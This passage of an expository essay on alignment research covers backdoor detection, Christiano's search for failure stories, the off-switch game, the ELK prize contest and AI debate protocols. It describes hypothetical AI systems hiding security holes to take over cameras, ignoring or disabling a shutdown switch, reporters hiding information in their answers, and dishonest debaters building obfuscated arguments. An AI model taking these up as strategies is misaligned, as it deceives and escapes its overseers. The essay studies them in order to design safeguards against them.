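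Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, calculated that a scheme would need a dimension of about 35,800 for the reduction to guarantee 128 bits of security. Schemes proposed for use have a dimension of about 1,000 and aim for 256 bits. If key size grows as the square of the dimension, as in Regev's original scheme, the key would be about 1,300 times as large. Even if one ignores the reduction's running time, the dimension would have to be about 9,400. Gärtner concludes that the reduction offers little support for practical schemes at the sizes in use, not that they are insecure. Defenders of the reduction see it as evidence that the design has no fundamental flaw. Newer reductions lose less. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (2022) contains versions that imply significantly better security if the best known lattice algorithms are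 close to optimal.

The premise about worst cases can also be wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some LWE problems built on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. As the size of each structured part grows, the algorithm solves these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. One of the encryption standards based on such lattices protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest version of these standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found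 no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind in Regev's theorem.

Despite its enormous loss, the lattice reduction can turn any instance into random ones that a solver cannot distinguish from other random instances. Alignment has no equivalent method. Such a method would have to turn a dangerous situation into ones that look ordinary to the model, so that the model could not err only in dangerous situations.

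### What impossibility results rule out

Some worst-case results show that a task is impossible. The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure answers correctly for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) apply this to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, published in a journal in 2021. They ask whether a perfect set of control strategies, written in precise code, could guarantee that a superintelligence harms nobody. The guarantee would require a checker that decides whether any given program will do harm. If a program does no harm itself, and an instruction to do something harmful is added to run once it finishes, the new program does harm exactly when the original stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

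This is a sound reduction, with the halting problem as the target and harm checking as the subproblem, and it shows that harm checking is at least as hard as the halting problem. But "hard" here means hard for some programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) includes the standard qualification that the theorem does not rule out a procedure that answers correctly for some inputs. Developers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. They can build systems that are easier to check, for example by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps, and they can refuse to run anything their checker can't settle. A checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid ever being wrong. To use the theorem against a real plan for containing AI, one would also have to show that the system is one of the hard cases. A system could also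 be too large to check in practice, but that would be a different argument.

The results on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are closer to practice. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting a planted backdoor can be as hard as breaking standard cryptography. In 2024 Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that defense is still sometimes possible, by removing a backdoor without detecting it.

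Their approach draws on the same idea of turning one instance into random ones. Suppose, as a simple case, that the right answers follow a linear rule, so the answer for x + r is always the answer for x plus the answer for r. A user who needs the answer for x but fears a trigger picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts. Each question taken alone is uniformly random, whatever x is. If the model gives wrong answers on 1 in 10,000 inputs, the result is wrong at most 1 time in 5,000, even if an attacker chose those inputs and included x. Doing this three times and taking the majority answer lowers the chance to about 1 in 8 million.

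This turns chosen errors into random ones, but only if the model behaves as a fixed function, with no memory that would let it connect the questions, and the right answers have a known structure. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in the answers to questions such as whether a research plan is safe.

### The case for typical-case standards

Worst-case standards can be impossible to meet. A driving system cannot guarantee that it will avoid every collision, whatever other drivers do, unless it never drives. Learning from examples fails a worst-case standard too. Suppose a program has seen 1,000 labelled pictures and any labelling of the remaining pictures is possible. Whatever it answers for those, some labelling makes every answer wrong. Programs do learn in practice because the labels people actually use are far from arbitrary, but a worst-case standard does not allow relying on that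 fact.

A worst-case guarantee is sometimes possible for a more modest target. For convex losses, the √T regret bound in Christiano's low-stakes argument holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the decisions. The bound guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as a reference policy, which may itself do badly.

Worst-case difficulty can also be a poor guide to practice. Engineers who check computer chips routinely solve logical formulas with many thousands of variables, although no known algorithm is fast on every formula. Any method that is acceptable in every case is also acceptable on average, so a worst-case standard is at least as hard to meet as an average-case one. It may still be easier to reason about, because it doesn't require describing a distribution of cases. Christiano's research method counts a single plausible failure story against a proposal. This is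 stricter than a typical-case standard but doesn't require a proof for every conceivable input.

A strict method may also fail Hubinger's test of whether developers can adopt it without losing their lead. In that case, a typical-case method that they do use could prevent more harm.

Typical-case standards cannot handle a system that looks for the exceptions. Developers who do not know whether a model is misaligned therefore have reason to apply a worst-case standard where its errors could be disastrous, which is often practical if those places are few. In the example with a million decisions, people could check all 10,000 security decisions themselves, which is 1 per cent of the work, and accept an average error rate on the other 990,000. This approach depends on knowing which decisions are dangerous. If the model can cause a disaster through decisions that nobody marked as sensitive, a standard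 based on the average error rate does not protect against it.

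## Searching for counterexamples

Alignment researchers can rarely refute a claim with a single agreed counterexample, as complexity theorists can, so they look for stories of how it could fail. Christiano describes his routine for doing this in *My research methodology* (2021).

### Propose, refute, repair

Christiano wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He starts with a simple training method that could produce a powerful AI but does nothing to make it safe. This is his benchmark, because developers may not adopt a safe method that performs much worse. He then proposes a safer method and tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or can't compete with the benchmark. He rejects the method if he finds even one such story.

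The first version of a story is usually vague, so he adds detail. If the details contradict each other, or something people know about the world, he drops the story and keeps the method for now. If the details are consistent, he changes the method to deal with the story and starts again. When he can't find a change that works, he examines the story more closely. He may decide that it depends on something he is willing to assume away, in which case he records the assumption and discards every story that violates it. In an explicit conditional, that assumption would be listed among the bridging assumptions.

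When he can't think of a failure story, he specifies the method more exactly, since a precise method is easier to break. If it still survives, it is ready for experiments. If every method fails, he looks for what the failure stories have in common, hoping to explain why alignment might be impossible in the worst case, which he would also count as a success. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent.

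A commenter compared this to counterexample-guided synthesis, a way of writing programs automatically. One piece of software proposes a program, and another searches for an input on which it fails. The first must then find a program that handles every failing input found so far. If the second proves that no failing input exists, the program is correct. Christiano relies on people to imagine counterexamples, so he never gets such a proof.

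### Three methods and their failure stories

The first of Christiano's three cases is training on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show if it takes various actions. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would score well.

In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that its predictive model easily captures but that people can't see in a video. The AI can use that influence to take over the cameras and show a scene that looks better than any real future, so its search picks such a plan. Christiano tests the story by making it more specific. For example, an AI trained to design a computing cluster might change some configuration files, creating a security hole nobody notices. It might then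 send an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker, and end up corrupting the benchmarks people use to judge the cluster.

Christiano thinks something like this would probably happen eventually, though it is far from certain. The story refutes the claim that getting good outcomes reduces to getting outcomes that people rate highly on video. It doesn't apply when the raters can see everything that matters, and people with better tools might still be able to rate outcomes well.

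In iterated amplification, people judge plans with the help of AI assistants, which might point out consequences the people missed. Training on these judgements produces a better AI, which assists in the next round. The hope is that any hard judgement breaks down into smaller ones that people and their assistants can handle.

Some knowledge doesn't break down like this. Christiano's example in the AXRP interview with Filan is the height of the Eiffel Tower. No series of simpler questions leads to the answer, so someone has to measure the tower or look it up. A neural network absorbs many such facts in training. In the failure story, an AI learns a model of physics from a huge amount of video and can then predict events off screen, such as what code a computer is running. Finding that model took far more computation than the trained AI could repeat, and the network has no room to store the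 intermediate results, so nobody can split the work into pieces for assistants to check. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind their competitors, while those who use it are back in the first story, because the computers off screen may be taking over the cameras.

This refutes the claim that amplification can bring out everything an AI has learned. Christiano applies the same story to debate. Amplification may still work for conclusions that the AI reaches step by step, because a person who has checked the earlier steps can judge the next one.

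Imitative generalisation is meant to cover the rest. Developers search for a description of the world that people can use, which Christiano compares to a reference manual. They score each candidate description by how plausible it looks and how well people can predict the data with it. People could then use the best one to work out whether a plan would tamper with the cameras.

In Christiano's first counterexample to this method, the AI models the world atom by atom and can easily read the video data off the simulated atoms. People with a manual based on that model could predict the video. An explanation of which atoms make up a person would not improve their predictions, and the added length would make the manual less probable under the scoring rule. The search therefore leaves the explanation out, so readers would know where the atoms are but could not tell from this where the people are.

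This story turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer is part of the world it would have to simulate and can't simulate itself in that much detail. Christiano then replaced the atom-level model with a more realistic one, which describes much of the world only roughly but uses concepts unlike ours. The manual can still predict the data without covering what people care about, and this time he found no contradiction. He concluded that the revised story breaks the most obvious versions of the method, though refined versions might still work.

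One commenter doubted that even this story ends in disaster, because people would notice that the manual didn't tell them what they wanted to know and could have the AI search for another. That might well be safe, but they would need a scoring rule that favours better manuals, and they would have to do without their best predictions in the meantime. The story may therefore show only that the method is uncompetitive, which is still enough for Christiano to reject it.

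### The off-switch game

Christiano found these counterexamples to methods he had worked on himself, but in another case the refutation came from other researchers. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. It aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

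Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits, a rational person will allow the plan when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

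Human error reduces the gain from waiting. If the person in this example chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting is better than acting only when p is below 0.4, the robot's probability that the plan is bad. A robot that is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good would wait only for someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

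Hadfield-Menell et al. (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, concluded that giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs. As a reduction claim, this means that getting a system to accept shutdown reduces to giving it the right uncertainty about what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described games in which a robot has such uncertainty and still ignores the off switch.

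In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, but both values it considers are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. Shutting down is worth 0, so the robot also carries on if the person then orders it to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, or 2.5 on average, and can gain at most 1.9 on average from the rest, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected result.

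Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is still correct, because it requires the robot to draw correct conclusions about the person's preferences from what the person does. The faulty robot can't do this. The true value, −50, isn't among the possibilities it considers, so no evidence will lead it there. We therefore need to add the condition that the robot's prior beliefs and its model of human preferences contain no error that affects the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors of this kind as future work. They also noted that the switch must be the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

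The added condition greatly weakens the claim, since people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong. Carey also tried some repairs. If the programmers force the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person has an expected gain of 0.9, but if the robot can take a route on which the button never works, the faulty robot takes it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward.

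Carey also found a gap in an earlier safeguard, in which a robot follows orders for a trial period and acts on its own only if it has learned to predict them accurately. A robot that can't tell a good action from a similar bad one might predict every order correctly and then always do the bad one. Carey suggested aiming for a small, verified shutdown module that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong, and that the system has no incentive to remove. He thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

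Later work has clarified the conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. It also shows that, if the person is not, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but a reduction would need uncertainty to be sufficient as well as necessary. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a general negative result for systems that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, shutdown earns nothing, tampering with the reward earns more than twice the best ordinary reward, and some states that people consider catastrophic have positive scores.

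### A contest to solve one problem

Christiano's third case leaves the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what people would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where he worked, named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In ARC's example, a camera films a diamond, and a thief may have tampered with the camera. One AI, the predictor, predicts what will happen. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers want a reporter that translates what the predictor knows, but they may get one that works out what a person watching the video would think, because both give the same answers whenever people can check.

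The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a contest in early 2022 in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which described ELK as unsolved in the worst case because ARC could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. To win a prize, a proposal had to deal with every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then looked for a new counterexample. It first reported judging 30 proposals from 25 people and awarding $70,000 to 8 of them. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC eventually received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

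One line of proposals went through several rounds of counterexamples. An honest reporter's answers depend on what really happened, so some entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state, but a reporter could then hide information in its choice of words. Entrants responded by stripping out the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. ARC's last counterexample was a reporter that hides information in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC granted that this counterexample needed a further pessimistic assumption, so it awarded prizes to the proposals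 that had got that far.

| Other proposals that won prizes | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Require answers to change only a little when the predictor's state changes a little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" changes everything |
| Shrink the predictor's state so that the reporter can't tell what people will believe | The best way to shrink it may rely on what people would believe |
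| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, starting with one simple enough for honesty to be easy | A stronger predictor may introduce a completely new way of predicting, for which imitating people is simpler |
| Change the predictor's state so that one answer changes, and check whether the other answers still make sense | The reporter may detect the change and make up answers that fit it |

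ARC's counterexamples usually assume that working out what people would believe is much simpler and faster than translating what the predictor knows. If that is false for real systems, some of the proposals might work. ARC was unsure whether the counterexample about shrinking the predictor's state was computationally feasible. It also admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

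The contest's broad search did not produce a solution to ELK, but the search was narrower than the 197 proposals suggest. ARC found that most of them explored approaches it had already considered, and that they converged more than it had expected.

### What counts as a plausible story

These refutations depend on what people accept as plausible. A commenter on *My research methodology* set out five standards that a developer might apply before being satisfied with a method:

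1. There is a story about how the method works.
2. After a serious search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. After such a search, nobody can think of a plausible failure.
4. After such a search, nobody can think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. In addition to the fourth standard, there is a written argument that the method won't fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

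The commenter placed Christiano at the third standard and asked how it differed from the fourth. Christiano answered that he saw little difference, since the remaining failure stories can gradually become less plausible. He regarded the fifth as a further step, and expected experiments to replace much of the theoretical work before researchers reached it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that one story seems to fit any alignment method: the developers fail to consider some situation, the model has learned a rule that doesn't work there, the situation arises, and something terrible happens. Christiano replied that he starts from stories like this but then asks what the rule is, what the situation is, and why the combination kills people. He asks for more detail only a limited number of times, because nobody can specify every parameter of a network, and he agreed that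 this takes discretion. Shah said he didn't think he could search for counterexamples this way himself, because he couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgements. That is a weakness in a standard of evidence, since two careful people could disagree about whether an alignment method has been refuted and have no way to settle it.

Shah also asked when a failure story is strong enough to stop work on a method. People had been raising problems with amplification for years, such as how people who each know only one language could translate between two. Christiano said he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that he may always have had one for amplification. He had discussed the translation example at a workshop in about 2016. In mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental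 additions. He saw no clear line between changing a method a lot and replacing it. On this account, a counterexample shows that a claim needs repair, but researchers still have to judge whether the repair is worth attempting.

Critics also object that the imagined models are unrealistic, since no neural network simulates physics atom by atom or reasons from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but expects powerful models to do similar things. He also doubts that a method which fails on simple models would work on complicated ones, because he knows of no method that relies on complexity. A larger and messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to have only such parts. This is a good answer if a method must work in every case, but it is less convincing for a claim about the systems developers are likely to build, since the simple model might never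 arise.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objected instead that the proposal was too loosely specified to evaluate. Christiano could answer each objection, but Yudkowsky thought each answer made other difficulties worse. He saw no way to settle all the details at once that would make the scheme work.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that aligned parts do not necessarily combine into an aligned whole. If honest, well-meaning people carry out the individual steps of a computer program that none of them understands, their good intentions have no effect on what the program does. He asked how a large group of assistants, each working for one day and able to learn algebra in that day, could come up with Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks. If they could do it only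 by running a process none of them understood, their being aligned would not make the result aligned.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts can form a misaligned whole, but claimed that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He therefore proposed starting with weak assistants that don't do any, combining them in ways that add none, and repeating the process. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far difficult thinking can be broken into pieces, and wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. He set aside Yudkowsky's own example because machine learning systems in 2018 were nowhere near inventing algorithms. Claude has since made the discovery behind the faster 3SUM algorithm, so that obstacle has gone.

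Yudkowsky also asked how training could produce a system that does a task and nothing else. It's easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, but he argued that only a very powerful AI could produce one. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He planned instead to use a smarter overseer that can tell when an action has a hidden bad effect, along with a way to make a system reliable even in its worst cases. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either turned out to be impossible.

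This exchange produced no counterexample, but it made many of the conditions for the reduction explicit. Amplification gives an aligned system if difficult thinking can be broken down without adding dangerous optimisation, if overseers can detect hidden effects, if developers can make systems reliable, and if all of this holds at every round. The exchange also limited how much extra computation the plan could use. Yudkowsky understood one version to need a million separate predictors. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would be.

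### What a failed search is worth

Christiano does not expect a proof that any method is safe. The best he hopes for is convincing arguments and some years in which people try without success to find a plausible failure story. The strength of that evidence depends on how they searched.

Suppose someone thinks a method has a 50 per cent chance of having a fatal flaw, and that any one search has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. After ten independent searches that find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 10 per cent. If the ten searchers think so much alike that their searches amount to one, it falls only to 44 per cent. If the claim is so vague that nothing would count as a flaw, the probability stays at 50 per cent however long they look.

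If people searching for flaws converged on similar ideas, as ARC's entrants did, their search would also be less informative. ARC learned more from each proposal by checking it against every earlier counterexample, and Christiano told Filan that he keeps a list of hard cases for the same purpose. This prevents people from repeating old mistakes, but it doesn't make them more likely to think of a new kind of failure.

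A claim's long survival is poor evidence for it unless people were looking for counterexamples. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai asked why the record of cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on practical systems in advance, and that designers often ignore them because they care too little about security. That explanation doesn't fit the encryption method OCB2, whose faulty security proof went unchallenged for years after the method became an international standard.

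How precisely a claim is stated matters as much as how hard people search for counterexamples. The off-switch theorem listed its assumptions, so Carey needed only ten months and a few small games to show which one the result depended on. Critics had been raising problems with amplification for years, but its defenders could respond each time by filling in the details differently. Surviving criticism in that way is hardly evidence for a claim.

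The searchers' ability matters too. Researchers' long failure to find a much faster 3SUM algorithm was poor evidence that an AI model would fail too. Most failure stories involve systems that understand the world better than the people checking them. If people have searched for a flaw and found nothing, that is some evidence that people won't find one, but weaker evidence that such a system won't.

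## Debate as a chain of conditionals

Researchers have written out and tested the debate reduction more fully than any other alignment reduction. UK AISI's version is a chain of conditionals that starts with the rules of a game between two AI systems, moves to the honesty of the trained systems, and ends with the safety of a particular use. Theorems cover some of the links, and others have no support yet.

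### The 2018 theorem

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't have to understand everything, because the debaters narrow the dispute. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by citing the documentation of a software library. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

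The 2018 theorem models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. If both debaters play optimally, such a judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving these problems may take exponentially many steps, far more than the judge could follow.

Suppose a computation takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, and a debater, Alice, claims that its answer is yes. She states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and so on. After 40 rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever she states, so Bob can always pick a false one. If her claim is true and she describes the memory correctly, every half is true and she wins.

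A further rule, cross-examination, extends the result to NEXP. This class contains problems whose yes answers have proofs so long that checking them can take exponential time. The debaters never write out the whole proof, so a dishonest Alice could describe it differently in different parts of the debate. To prevent this, the judge lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice that doesn't know which way the debate went, and Bob can point out any conflicting answers.

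Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. In the example, Alice has to know what the memory contains after half a trillion steps, and Bob has to know which half of her account is false. Proponents of debate hoped that trained models would have learned shortcuts that let them find their way through enormous arguments anyway.

### Obfuscated arguments

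*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people played the game by arguing about physics problems in front of hired judges. To qualify, a judge had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

Several tricks worked for dishonest debaters at first, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater who claims 99.99 per cent certainty looks better 98 per cent of the time than an honest one who correctly claims 98 per cent. A scoring rule that heavily penalises overconfidence removes that advantage. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake, and the researchers found no rule that prevented this. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

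They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater points to a fast test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
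2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

Both debaters know that at least one of these is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one to attack could use that ability to find a factor of RSA-2048, which nobody can do. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. If the debate keeps dividing the range, it will almost certainly end on a narrow range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

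Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than testing. They were more worried by the physics debates, where the false arguments looked much like true ones. They also describe how to construct such arguments. A debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. Dividing each statement in the same way doubles the number of statements each round, with still only one false, and gives 8,192 after 13 rounds.

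Random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If the argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, 100 random checks find the flaw 1 per cent of the time, and a judge who wants a 90 per cent chance of finding it has to check 9,000 steps. Random checks work well when a false conclusion needs many false steps. If 500 of the 10,000 steps had to be false, 100 checks would find at least one more than 99 per cent of the time.

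Judges can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because true arguments often take that form too. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, each argument had more than 20 steps before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

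They therefore narrowed the claim, writing that with realistic debaters a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing resources to verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, this narrows the claim from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, a class in which one party supplies a polynomial-length proof and a checker tests it using random numbers. They also noted that debate, like amplification, does not reach what experts know from experience and could not justify step by step.

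The 2018 theorem is still correct. The counterexample concerns its premise about unlimited computing power, which researchers could identify because the theorem stated it.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) offered a first repair. Alice writes out her argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, Bob picks one, and the judge checks it. An obfuscated argument fails because Bob can go through all 10,000 steps himself, predicting what a person would say about each. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the opponent has far more. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

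The drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why this may be impossible. A model may have learned heuristics from a vast amount of data, so that its own reasoning is short but a version that people can check is enormous. Suppose a model reasons in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If the debaters expanded only the step in dispute, they would write 2,000 steps, but the obfuscated arguments problem would return because Bob would have to know which of the 1,000 steps to dispute.

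The post also describes how Bob could expose a bluff. If Alice claims to know that a range contains no factors, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product's factors. He knows the answer, so he can show that she doesn't. This works only if Bob can invent problems of the right kind together with their answers. The post's counterexample is a puzzle that asks for an input to a hash function that produces a particular kind of output, since nobody can easily find even one such puzzle together with its solution. A reader pointed out that Alice might also recognize Bob's invented problems and admit ignorance only on those. One of the researchers replied that they didn't know a useful way to state how similar the invented problems must be to the original.

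Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a computer-checked proof in Lean of the theorem behind doubly-efficient debate and called the theorem fairly simple. According to the project's page, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers the correctness of the main protocol. It measures time only by counting questions to the model of human judgement, and it leaves out memory. It can't show that real people judge steps as the model assumes.

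### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to make it safe again to expand only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then says whether his estimate for the current claim was too high or too low, and chooses which subclaim to debate next. If she named the right direction, she is rewarded according to how far his new estimates differ from his old one. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

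Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick one and would usually pick wrongly. Under the new rules, he gives each subclaim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably continue with a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that subclaim the same way, the next estimate is off by about 0.01, so she earns almost nothing.

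Suppose that Alice's claim is true and Bob dishonestly gives it a 30 per cent chance. If his estimates for her subclaims imply 90 per cent, Alice collects the difference. To avoid this, he has to lie about some of the subclaims too. She continues with the one where his estimate is furthest from the truth, until either he changes his story or the human judge contradicts him. The payments grow from round to round, so the last one covers all her earlier losses.

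The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if an honest Alice can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable, she is guaranteed a certain minimum expected reward, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to that minimum times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Together they give Alice an incentive to answer correctly.

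Stability limits how fast small errors add up. If every subclaim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most s times that chance, where s is a fixed number. For example, suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so s is 4. For a claim that needs all of its 10,000 steps to be correct, s is 10,000.

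Without stability, Bob can defeat a true argument. If a claim depends on all 100 steps of an argument, he can justify his 30 per cent estimate by giving each step a 98.8 per cent chance and treating the steps as independent. Each estimate is nearly right, so Alice gains almost nothing from disputing it. The protocol is then less useful because it fails to reward a true answer, but it still doesn't reward a false one, since soundness doesn't require stability.

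An exception is Brown-Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that Alice could make an unstable argument stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote. Safety would then depend on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Three studies that relied on the same faulty instrument would count as three votes.

The theorem also requires Alice's failures to be rare. Suppose s is 4, a debate has five rounds, and developers want Alice to be right on at least 95 per cent of questions. She can then lack a stable argument on only about 2.4 questions in a million, and the same limit applies to questions where she can't answer all her own subclaims. The limit is so strict because her reward for an honest answer is only 1/4,096, while she may lose as much as 1 on a question she can't defend. If s is 1.5, which is possible when three pieces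 of evidence all agree and a majority is enough, the limit is about 1 question in 1,100.

The computation Bob needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round. One factor in the theorem is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and developers have to rely on training to find him.

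Barnes was impressed by the technical work in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In 2020 she and Christiano had asked how to tell a false argument with a hidden flaw from a true argument in which every step matters. The prover-estimator protocol doesn't reward either kind of argument.

### An error in the theorem

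The main theorem that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras posted in June 2025 was wrong. According to a footnote in the paper's July 2026 revision, the error came from the definition of stability. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found and fixed it, and joined the paper as authors.

The error concerned the difference between marginal and conditional probabilities. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, and its conditional probability is its chance given the answers to other subclaims. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same difference in their experiments. If exactly one of two subclaims is true and nobody knows which, each has a marginal probability of 50 per cent. Given that the first is true, the second has a probability of zero. An estimate can therefore be nearly right as a marginal probability and completely wrong as a conditional one. The corrected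 definition uses marginal probabilities. In the corrected protocol, Bob also gives a probability for every possible combination of answers, so his work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims.

Lean had not caught the error. *Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, May 2025) reported a Lean proof about only one tool that the soundness argument needed, a method of producing estimates that nobody with limited computing power can tell from the truth. The corrected paper uses a different method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do jokingly thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

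The correction appeared thirteen months after the theorem, whereas the error in OCB2's security proof went undetected for fourteen years. A developer who used the theorem before the correction would have relied on a false statement.

### What 2026 settled

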